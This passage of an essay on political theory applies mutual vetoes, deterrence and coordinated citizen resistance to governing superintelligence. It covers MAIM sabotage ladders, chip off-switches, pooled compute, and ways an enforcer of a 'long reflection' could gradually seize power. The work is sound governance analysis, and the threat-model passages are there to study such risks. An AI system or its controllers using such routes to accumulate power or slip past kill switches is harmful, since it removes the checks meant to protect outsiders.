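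Madison also worried about united majorities, and he hoped that a large republic would contain so many different interests that an unjust majority would seldom form. Nine rich allies have fewer differences, and all nine would gain if they kept the resources of space for themselves. A founder that objected might use its kill switch on behalf of the outsiders, if it could do so alone and the AI was not yet running elsewhere. But it would give up its own share of the gains to protect people who do not vote for its government.

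The outsiders would be safer with a blocking right of their own. They would have to obtain it before the project succeeded, while their threats still gave them some bargaining power.

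## Giving several parties the power to stop one another

A blocking right for outsiders would be a kind of mutual veto. Advocates of mutual vetoes argue that a party can sometimes stop an unwilling actor without being stronger than it. A country that could never conquer a larger one might still wreck a single laboratory or launch site there. If enough parties could do this to one another, they would stop irreversible moves without any one of them being dominant.

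### Calhoun's veto and Deudney's third kind of order

The American politician John C. Calhoun proposed a system of mutual vetoes in *A Disquisition on Government* (1851), published the year after he died. He thought separate departments of government would not protect a minority for long, because a majority that kept winning elections would eventually control them all. He wanted laws to need a "concurrent majority", in which each major interest in the community must agree to a law or be able to stop its execution. He wrote that this "negative power" to block action "makes the constitution", while the positive power to act "makes the government".

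He answered people who expected deadlock by saying that juries have to be unanimous and usually are, because jurors know they must agree before they can go home. The comparison is not very close, since jurors seldom have anything to gain from the verdict.

Calhoun was defending slavery. He owned slaves, and in 1837 he told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". A Southern veto would have kept the more populous North from restricting it. A veto protects its holders even when they harm people who have no veto. Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850, but Calhoun did not count them among the interests that had to consent.

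In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody can restrain their neighbors, and under hierarchy, where nobody can restrain their ruler. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order whose members bind one another so that none can dominate. His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, though his argument has nothing to do with slavery. The states kept their own militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 men on the eve of the Civil War. Deudney thinks such a union has to grow as weapons reach further, and that because of nuclear weapons it should now cover the whole world.

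His example also ended after about 70 years, in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. A union would have to last more than a hundred times longer to span MacAskill's reflection.

### Why more vetoes mean fewer changes

George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), gives the general result. A veto player is anyone who has to agree before a policy can change. If $W_i$ is the set of policies that player $i$ prefers to the present one, then $n$ players can move only to a policy in

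$$W_1 \cap W_2 \cap \dots \cap W_n.$$

Another player adds another set to the intersection, which may shrink as a result but can never grow.

Suppose a budget stands at 50, any player can veto a change, and each prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal. A player who wants 60 will accept anything between 50 and 70, and one who wants 80 will accept anything between 50 and 110, so they can agree on anything between 50 and 70. A third player who wants 70 wouldn't narrow that range, because they would accept everything in it. If the third player wanted 40 instead, no change would be possible, because they would veto any increase and the other two would veto any cut.

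This seems well suited to a long reflection, which is meant to prevent certain changes. But Tsebelis also finds that judges and officials have more freedom when many players hold vetoes, because the players can seldom agree to overrule them. If an enforcer's orders needed the consent of nine governments, it might still come to act on its own, and any one of the nine could block an attempt to restrain it.

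A more basic problem is that Tsebelis's players decide together, while an irreversible move is usually made by one party alone. A company that switches on a superintelligence does not hold a vote first, so nobody can stop it by voting no. A veto on irreversible moves therefore has to be a power to halt what another party is doing, for example by cutting off its electricity, withholding its chips or destroying its equipment. It also has to work in time, since a fleet of space probes may be out of reach soon after launch.

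An ordinary veto can even make things worse. If several parties must agree before they stop a defector, the defector or an ally among them can use the veto to protect an irreversible move.

### Nine keyholders

Suppose that nine people hold keys to a weapon that can destroy laboratories and launch sites. Each has a 0.2 chance of being corrupt, and so willing to misuse it, and a separate 0.2 chance of being obstructive, and so unwilling to use it even when they should. All these chances are independent. If $X$ is the number of corrupt keyholders and the weapon needs $k$ keys, the chance that they can abuse it is

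$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{j=k}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.2^{j}\, 0.8^{9-j}.$$

Paralysis takes at least $10-k$ obstructive keyholders, which gives the following results.

| Keys needed | Chance of abuse | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | under one in a million |
| 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | under one in a million | 87% |

Requiring five of nine keys seems like a good compromise, at least for a while. But if nine new keyholders took over every ten years, the chance that a corrupt majority would hold the keys at some point in 500 years would be about 63%.

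The table's figures depend heavily on the keyholders being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something corrupts all nine at once, such as a shared ideology or a flaw in locks from a shared supplier, and that each keyholder's overall risk of corruption is still 20%. The chance of abuse is then about 5.7% if the weapon needs five keys and 5% if it needs nine, and the latter is roughly 100,000 times the earlier figure for nine. Requiring nine keys instead of five now reduces the risk of abuse by less than one percentage point, but if obstruction is still independent, it raises the chance of paralysis from 2% to 87%. If the keyholders are either all corrupt or all honest, the chance of abuse is 20% however many keys the weapon needs. Nine keyholders who dislike one another and buy their locks from different firms are therefore much safer than nine allies.

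As with the separate bodies inside a single enforcer, permitting an irreversible move should need many keys, and halting one should need few. If one key were enough for a halt, a forbidden move would almost never get through, but there would be an 87% chance that somebody corrupt could halt a harmless project. People could accept that risk if a halt meant a week without electricity, but not if it meant a missile strike.

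### Poland, the Security Council and the Baruch Plan

Calhoun admired the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, where a single deputy could use the *liberum veto* ("free veto") to end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. He noted that this government had lasted more than two centuries and had helped save Vienna from the Turks.

A deputy first used the veto to break up a session in 1652. Of the roughly 150 parliaments that met between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto, and only one passed any during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. Foreign governments were willing to buy vetoes. The lower house had about 170 deputies, so if each had just an independent 1% chance of selling his veto, the chance that at least one would sell was about 82%.

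The veto helped keep Polish kings from becoming tyrants. It also kept Poland from enlarging its army, which a 1717 law had limited to 24,000 men, while Prussia alone had about 80,000 by 1740. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791. By 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria, which the veto had never bound, had divided up the whole country. Calhoun conceded that the principle had gone too far in Poland, but he blamed the country's fall on neighbors who meddled in the election of its kings.

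The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have cast about 300 vetoes since 1946, nearly half of them by the Soviet Union and then Russia. In February 2022, eleven of the fifteen members voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The veto let Russia block the Council without giving anyone the power to stop Russia. The Council was able to back the defense of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Forethought cites the risk of stalemate in the Council as one reason to prefer the smaller AGI project it proposes to one led by the United Nations.

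Defenders of the Council would say that its veto is meant to keep the great powers from going to war with one another, which they have mostly avoided. But this is a reason to let great powers do as they like, and an enforcer of a long reflection could not accept that.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, tried to solve this problem in June 1946. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The UN Security Council would punish violators, and its permanent members would lose their veto over punishment: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and insisted on keeping the veto. In December, the commission approved the plan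 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan failed for more reasons than the veto clause. Stalin already had a bomb program, and he had little reason to trust a Council on which most members sided with the United States. Even with more goodwill, the order of the plan's steps would have been a problem, because the weaker side would have had to accept inspection while the stronger side was still armed.

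The Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which Baruch based his plan, contains a more useful idea for mutual vetoes. It proposed spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among different countries. A government that seized those on its territory would still need time to make bombs, and other countries would have plants of their own to respond with. That would have given each side some power to counter the other without asking the Council.

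### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how states could veto one another's AI projects through sabotage, without a vote. They expect a state to feel threatened when a rival nears superintelligence, because the rival will either lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the state to sabotage the project before it is finished. If all the major powers know this, none of them can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

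The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. States would start with spying and covert interference in the training of AI models, and could go on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To make the standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain their ladders to one another in advance and to build data centers far from cities. Later, states could agree to inspections and perhaps to jointly controlled off-switches.

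The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to wreck an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

MAIM relies on wrecking a project being potentially much easier than completing it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to hide underground easily. They also say that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These conditions would all have to last for as long as anyone relied on the veto.

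### Would rivals see it coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could watch each other well enough. First, chips and data centers are incomplete signs of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had taken far less hardware than they expected. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report. Third, the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Fourth, the spying itself can cause a crisis, especially since agents who learn how far a rival has got may also steal what their own side needs to overtake it. A Modern War Institute commentary similarly questions whether rivals would recognize the critical threshold in time.

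Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms, because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of making a bid in any given year, and spies detect 95% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 16% of their alarms would be real. A state would still attack after every alarm if it considered domination more than about five times as bad as a needless attack. The rival would know this and might attack first.

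Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing toward superintelligence, with or without MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lends this some support, warning that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and say that most projections allow months or years between that and superintelligence. They don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how devastating the attack would have to be.

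The escalation ladder seems to be Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to false alarms. If the first response is a minor cyberattack, a mistake does much less damage than a needless missile strike. But the ladder only helps states that are able to use the milder responses. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

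In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds circular reasoning in the argument. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but states need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, which solves the problem if the early spying is good enough. Abecassis would rather move the red line back to activities that outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers. That line would be easier to enforce, but countries would also lose many harmless uses of AI.

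### Would sabotage be enough?

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other's AI projects, and both projects slowed but did not stop.

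Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals destroy it, so it may have little to lose by going ahead.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much this matters. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a nuclear first strike succeeds, $D$ the cost of the retaliation if it fails, and $I$ a fixed cost of trying. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

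$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.1$, $I = 10$ and $D = 1{,}000$, the prize would have to exceed 9,100. The paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent of the second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. If a failed bid for AGI costs only the investment, then $D$ is zero and the threshold falls to 100, even though rivals still stop nine attempts out of ten. States could raise the threshold again by threatening wider attacks, as they would at the top of the MAIM ladder, but Abecassis thinks this would make the standoff much more dangerous.

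Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a state that refuses to be deterred, because it slows the project, forces the state to spend money on protection, and makes the state's intentions clear to others. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly reply that the project stops anyway.

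These replies are good if the aim is to gain a few years, but weaker for a long reflection, which a single successful attempt would end. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%.

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND Corporation researchers behind the earlier critique, would give up the veto. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for deciding when to try. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, since the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to disarm the other. He proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then disperse, hide and harden their own so that an attack would be pointless. Frelinger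 and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say explicitly that their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI.

Resilience may well make war less likely, but nobody can veto a data center that can survive sabotage. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no moment at which one country could seize control of everything. If he is wrong, countries that had followed his advice would have no quick way to stop the leading country.

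### Pooling the computers

A 2026 "multi-sovereign" extension of MAIM would make the veto easier to use. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few monitored sites far from cities, and only it could develop frontier AI. States would run the resulting models there for approved purposes. The organization could cut off a member that broke the rules, first from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power. Harsher measures would need more votes.

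The members would also hold vetoes that don't depend on the organization and are meant to work even if someone captures it. About 30% of the members could together switch off computing facilities remotely, although the exact figure is open, and a large enough minority could impose a pause in AI progress. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could destroy a site by itself.

Suppose any three of nine members could switch off a site. Given the risks in the keyholder table, there is a 26% chance that at least three members would be corrupt and could switch it off without good reason. Keeping a dangerous project running would take at least seven corrupt members, and the chance of that is only 0.03%. The rule is sensible if members can soon switch a site on again. However, members might still threaten to shut down computers that other countries' economies depend on and demand payment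 for not doing so, as Polish deputies sold their vetoes.

Pooling also helps with observability, because few companies make the best chips and inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to the site. However, by the proposal's own estimate, better methods make a given amount of hardware about ten times as effective every year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in three years. The organization would have to supervise smaller and smaller collections of computers, until it was watching universities and ordinary businesses.

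A host country could also seize the site on its territory, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report feared governments would do with nuclear plants. To guard against this, the proposal would put off-switches in the chips and use missiles if the switches fail. Whoever designed the switches could then become a common cause of failure, in which case having nine keys would be little better than having one.

Getting the leading country to join may be harder still. It would have to give up its lead, as the Baruch Plan asked the United States to do, and also let other countries switch off its computers. The proposal relies partly on pressure from France, Britain and other states, which would announce in advance that they might respond to unsupervised AI development with measures that could escalate to strikes on data centers. The proposal's author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. That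 caution seems right, because threatening a nuclear power's data centers could start the war that the vetoes are meant to prevent.

Even a working system would stop only actions that at least one veto-holder wanted to stop. Its members, like the nine founders of the proposed AGI project, might all gain by dividing the resources of space among themselves, and then none of them would use their veto.

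## Limits that citizens enforce together

When the veto-holders all profit from the same deal, most of humanity may have neither a vote nor an off-switch. But rulers need a lot of help from the people they rule. David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), was surprised that the few govern the many so easily, since the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

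Hume thought a government's power rests mainly on people's beliefs about whether it benefits them, whether it has a right to rule, and who has a right to property. He considered money and fear secondary, because a ruler can reward or frighten the public only if enough people already obey him. Hampton reached a similar conclusion from Hobbes's own premises. But a ruler's dependence on obedience restrains him only if people refuse his orders together, since a guard who refuses alone usually goes to prison.

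### Guards in a circle

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz took up Juvenal's question and described how just three guards can ensure that every guard is watched. Guard 1 watches both a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Hobbes's regress argument failed to rule out this circle.

Hurwicz presents the circle as a special case, and it works only if watching someone makes him behave. Suppose guard 1 steals a treasure worth 90 and offers each of the other two a third. Guard 2 can report him for a reward of 20, or take his 30 and risk a fine of 50 if guard 3 reports them both. He will keep quiet if he is more than 87.5% sure that guard 3 will too. The circle removes the need for an infinite series of guards, but whether the three stay honest or share the treasure still depends on whether they expect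 honesty or silence from one another.

Hurwicz puts more weight on elections. If inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt, voters can dismiss the supervisors, who then have a reason to discipline the inspectors. The inspectors protect the voters, among others, so this arrangement is also circular. He believes that a few people, whom he calls intervenors, refuse on principle to be corrupt and have enough standing to improve others' behavior. But self-interest can be enough to make people act against corruption. In one case he describes, officials took bribes and passed a share up to their superiors, until senior judicial officials organized a sting that also advanced their own careers.

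Economists often call an arrangement self-enforcing if nobody can gain by changing only his own behavior. Hurwicz objects that they may have counted only the legal choices, when people can also cheat. A limit on a ruler is properly self-enforcing when everyone who could break it finds it in their interest to keep it, given what the others will do, even when robbery and rebellion are among the choices.

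### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, builds the ruler's illegal choices into the game. A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B. He can respect both, rob both, or rob one and give the other a share. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to resist. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in.

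The table gives the payoffs for the ruler, group A and group B, in that order. The numbers are from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which reports a laboratory experiment based on Weingast's game. A robbed group loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3, because half of the loot is destroyed.

| Ruler's choice | Nobody resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
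|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob A and give B a share | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler robs both groups, each has a decent reason to resist. A group that stays quiet gets 2, and one that resists gets 7 if the other joins in and 1 if it doesn't. Resisting is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other group will too.

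The ruler does better by dividing A and B. If he robs A and gives B a share, B gets 9 by standing by and at most 8 by resisting. A knows B will stand by, so A does not resist either. The ruler's payoff rises from 6 to 8, although the total for all three falls from 22 to 19.

This can change if they play the game year after year. Suppose each group resists any robbery of either one, but if a group ever fails to do so, trust ends and the ruler robs both every year from then on. When the ruler offers B a share of A's property, B can take 9 now and 2 in every later year, or resist for 7 now and 8 in every later year. With $\delta$ again as the yearly discount factor, B will resist if

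$$7 + \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 9 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{4}.$$

So B only has to value next year's income at a quarter of this year's. The ruler can work this out, so he robs nobody.

Very patient players can also get stuck in the opposite pattern, where the ruler robs A every year and nobody resists. If A expects B to stand by, A has no reason to resist, and B gains nothing by resisting alone. Both patterns are stable, and which one a country ends up in depends on what its people expect of one another.

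Weingast thinks citizens are unlikely to unite against violations without help, because the two groups have different interests and may disagree about what counts as a violation. A constitution can help by defining violations in advance. Each group then knows which acts both should resist, and knows that the other group knows this too. Dragu and Polborn make a similar argument about the officials who would have to carry out a violation of human rights. If everyone knows the law and knows that everyone else does, an official who receives an illegal order can better predict what his colleagues will do. Soldiers deciding whether to join a coup also have to guess what other soldiers will do.

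Irreversible moves can undermine this solution. In Weingast's game, B defends A because it fears being robbed later. But if the ruler could claim the galaxy and permanently give B a good share, B would get 9 every year by standing by, or 7 once and then 8 every year by defending A. B would stand by however patient it was. An enforcer that could credibly promise this to half of humanity could therefore rob the other half.

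### Supporters who can depose a ruler

Such promises are hard to make believable. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Roger Myerson (2008) treats this as a basic problem for anyone who seeks power. A leader needs captains to fight for him and recruits them by promising rewards after the victory, but once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

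In Myerson's model, challengers arrive at random, and a leader with $n$ captains beats a rival with $m$ captains with probability

$$\frac{n^s}{n^s + m^s},$$

where $s$ measures how much a larger force helps. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain will desert him, but the others won't hear about it. He is therefore tempted to trim his payroll after each victory, and the captains know this, so he can recruit only as many as they believe he will want to keep.

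A leader can do better by gathering his captains in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them. Even a courtier's unexpected absence may warn them. If the leader cheats one captain, they all stop supporting him, and the next challenger removes him.

For example, suppose that ruling brings in 100 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, the discount rate is 5% a year, and $s = 1.5$. Against a rival force of equal size, an absolute leader could credibly keep 13 captains and a leader with a court could keep 16. A force of 16 would beat one of 13 about 58% of the time, so a leader can become stronger by giving his supporters the means to bring him down.

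This explains well why even autocrats accept some limits, but those limits protect the captains. Myerson says explicitly that the essential agreement is between the leader and his active supporters, not between the leader and the population. A court that makes a ruler's promises believable may even worsen Weingast's problem, because it also helps the ruler buy B's support against A. If the enforcer of a long reflection answered only to its own officers, they might punish it for failing to share the galaxy with them.

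The population is safer if it belongs to the ruler's court. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) describes how representative assemblies and democracy give all citizens political privileges that autocracies extend only to local gentry. But millions of citizens cannot meet at court, so they need another way to learn when to act together.

James Fearon argued in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) that elections can help citizens enforce limits on a ruler together. Each citizen sees a little of how the government performs, but nobody knows how many others are dissatisfied. An election adds up these private impressions and makes the total public. Its date is known in advance, so if the ruler cancels the vote or blatantly rigs it, everyone can see this and knows that others can too. People can treat that as the signal to revolt, and a ruler who expects this will hold the election and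 leave if he loses.

This helps explain why a defeated government obeys Popper's rule that citizens can dismiss it without bloodshed. Subtle fraud is harder to deal with, because citizens may not notice it. Fearon argues that a ruler may still stay honest if independent organizations can estimate how much fraud there was.

### England after 1688

The standard historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II attacked the political strongholds of the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leading members of both parties joined to remove him. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed acts that the Crown must not repeat, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Weingast applies his model to this case, and it fits closely. The Whigs correspond to group A and the Tories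 to group B, and the Bill of Rights recorded what both groups would resist in future.

Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North had argued in 1989 that the revolution made the Crown's promises believable. In a passage reproduced in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they say that rules have very different effects when the sovereign can easily change them. After 1688, the Crown could not easily change the rules, because Parliament controlled taxation and had shown it could remove a king. Their main evidence is government borrowing. The Crown's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% by the late 1730s.

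Other historians doubt that the constitution explains so much. Gregory Clark (1996) studied private returns on land and other property and found no sign that the revolution had made property more secure. Alejandra Irigoin and Regina Grafe, in *Bounded Leviathan* (2012), questioned whether North and Weingast's account applies outside England. They argue that the Spanish monarchy, which writers often treat as the typical unchecked state, had to bargain with towns and territories that controlled much of its revenue. It could borrow quite cheaply without a revolution like England's, and its trouble was that it had too little power over its local authorities.

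These criticisms weaken the claim about economic growth more than the claim about limits. If Irigoin and Grafe are right, Spain's towns also restrained their king, without a national parliament or a famous document. But in that case, the interest rates are poor evidence that a constitution was what restrained the king in England. Lenders might also have been responding to higher taxes, which made repayment easier.

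The English also had help from William of Orange, who landed with roughly 15,000 soldiers from the Dutch Republic, and many of James's officers deserted to him. No outside army could help people resist an enforcer that covered the whole world.

Few countries have matched England's success. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years. If every constitution failed at that constant rate, only about 1.3% would last 100 years. The American one has lasted more than 230, so some constitutions are clearly much more durable than others.

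Constitutions may last longer if they protect people strong enough to overthrow them. A powerful minority that expects to lose everything at the next election has little reason to let it happen. This could justify rules that frustrate majorities. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) defend such rules against the complaint that they are undemocratic in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*.

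Limits that citizens enforce together can protect some people while leaving others enslaved. Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. About 900,000 people were enslaved in the United States then. Groups with enough power to threaten the government could agree on limits that protected them from one another, but the people they enslaved had no part in the agreement.

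### Resistance in the laboratory and at the polls

Historical cases rarely show what people expected of one another, which is easier to study in a laboratory. Cason and Mui had 522 participants at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia play the game in the table above for real money. In each group of three, one person was the leader, and the other two, the responders, decided whether to resist. The instructions described the game in neutral words, without reference to rulers or robbery. Most sessions lasted about 50 rounds. In some sessions, the responders could privately send each other nonbinding messages about what they intended to do.

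Leaders soon learned to divide the responders by robbing only one of them. In the first ten rounds, the responders jointly resisted about 69% of attempts to rob them both. After that, over 95% of robberies had a single victim. The next table covers the rounds after the twentieth.

| Who played together | Joint resistance to a divided robbery, without messages | The same, with messages | How often leaders robbed, without messages | The same, with messages |
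|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 7% | 15% | 93% | 75% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 14% | 22% | 67% | 44% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 8% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Same group for a random period, 8 rounds on average | 10% | 27% | 88% | 53% |

Repeated play helped less than Weingast's model might suggest. One reason is that the leader can take revenge. Robbery became the norm in some of the eight-round games. In nine of these, only the favored responder resisted the first robbery, and in eight of the nine, the leader robbed that person next. When Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%.

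Messages helped because they revealed whether the favored responder was willing to act. Joint resistance followed at most 4% of the time when that person did not signal an intention to resist, and between 48% and 70% of the time when both responders did. *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when participants could write freely instead of sending a restricted message. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each player with a small group and found similar rates of robbery and resistance.

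Joint resistance also varied widely between sessions. With fixed groups and messages, it was 89% in one session and zero in another. Such variation would be expected if the game has several stable patterns and small early accidents determine which one emerges.

Students in a laboratory risk little, which probably makes them braver than people facing an army. But they also meet as strangers, without the churches, unions and parties through which real citizens learn to trust one another. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a real population would resist. The effects of secrecy and communication seem more likely to carry over, because real rulers also punish people who defy them.

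In a democracy, citizens can often defend the rules at much less risk by voting against a candidate who threatens those rules. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik studied how many Americans would do this. They asked a national sample to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with different parties and policies, some of whom also supported undemocratic acts such as ignoring unfavorable court rulings. They concluded that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred because the candidate supported such acts.

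In Weingast's terms, the candidate's supporters are B. They lose something when he breaks the rules, but they would lose more if the other party won. If just 3.5% of voters switch sides, the margin changes by seven points, which can decide a close election but would not stop a candidate who was going to win by ten. An enforcer whose intervention favored one side of a passionate debate about the future should expect most people on that side to excuse a lot of its rule-breaking.

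### Tyranny by the same logic

Expectations that protect a constitution can also protect a tyrant. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986) describes an extreme case in which every subject, including the soldiers and police, hates the ruler. They obey anyway, because each expects that if he disobeys, the others will obey an order to punish him. Their expectations are correct, since the others obey for the same reason. Hume had already noticed that a tyrant's own physical strength reaches only a little way, and that the rest of his power depends on our own opinion "or on the presumed opinion of others".

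More brutality can make such a ruler safer. Suppose that a subject who joins a revolt gains 5 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, compared with staying at home. He needs to be over 95% sure of success before he will join. If he would lose only 5 from a failed revolt, he would need to be just over 50% sure. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes people will rise against a captured enforcer, because the worst enforcers would be the most dangerous to resist.

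A tyrant also has strong reason to keep people from learning what others think. Cason and Mui mention that the Chinese government had recently begun requiring microblog users to verify their real names before posting. Their experiments suggest why this would work, since responders did much better when the leader could not see their messages or tell who had resisted. They add that even nonpolitical clubs can threaten a ruler who divides and conquers, because members learn whom they can rely on.

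Knowing that citizens could limit a ruler together tells us little about whether they will. Levinson (2011) asks a related question about constitutions: why should the courts and separation of powers that people expect to hold politicians to their commitments be any more stable than the commitments themselves? Coordination is part of the answer, because when everyone expects everyone else to follow a constitution, anyone who ignores it alone is likely to fail. But a tyranny is stable for the same reason, and either can collapse quickly once expectations change.

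Citizens therefore have a large advantage if they start out with a habit of resisting together. Defending elections that have taken place on time for a century is much easier than organizing the first one under a dictator. People who wanted to limit an enforcer of a long reflection would need to establish that habit before the enforcer became strong.

### Lines that people can see

Citizens would also need to agree on what to resist. *Missing Discussions* (2023), a study of why Islamic political thought developed no tradition of institutional limits on rulers, discusses rulers who are bound by divine law. Such a law might fix a tax at 10% but set few rules for how the ruler may spend the money. His subjects could easily agree that he had broken the law if he collected 12%, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether he had broken it by building a wasteful palace.

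"No irreversible moves" is more like the rule about spending. Suppose ten groups must each decide whether the enforcer has crossed the line, and resistance succeeds only if at least eight of them act. If the violation is obvious, such as a canceled election, each group might have a 95% chance of recognizing it, which gives a 99% chance that at least eight will. If the violation is arguable and each group has a 60% chance of recognizing it, the chance that at least eight will falls to 17%. In practice, the chance that eight groups act would be even lower, because groups that expected too little support would not act.

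An enforcer could exploit this gradually. It might begin by stopping a launch that nearly everyone fears. Next it could declare an unpopular group's genetic experiments irreversible, and then say the same of a religious movement that was spreading too fast. Each time, most people would be in B's position, watching someone else lose and perhaps gaining a little from it. By the time they agreed the enforcer had gone too far, it might have much more power than it started with.

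People could reduce the problem by agreeing to resist if the enforcer broke a rule that anyone can check. For example, they might resist if it missed an election, stayed on past a fixed date, or used force without publishing a judge's order within a week. Some violations would be harmless mistakes, and people might sensibly decide not to revolt over a late document even if they had promised to. An enforcer could also follow every procedure while secretly preparing to claim the galaxy, and people relying on these rules would not find out until it was too late to resist.

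## Having no guardian at all

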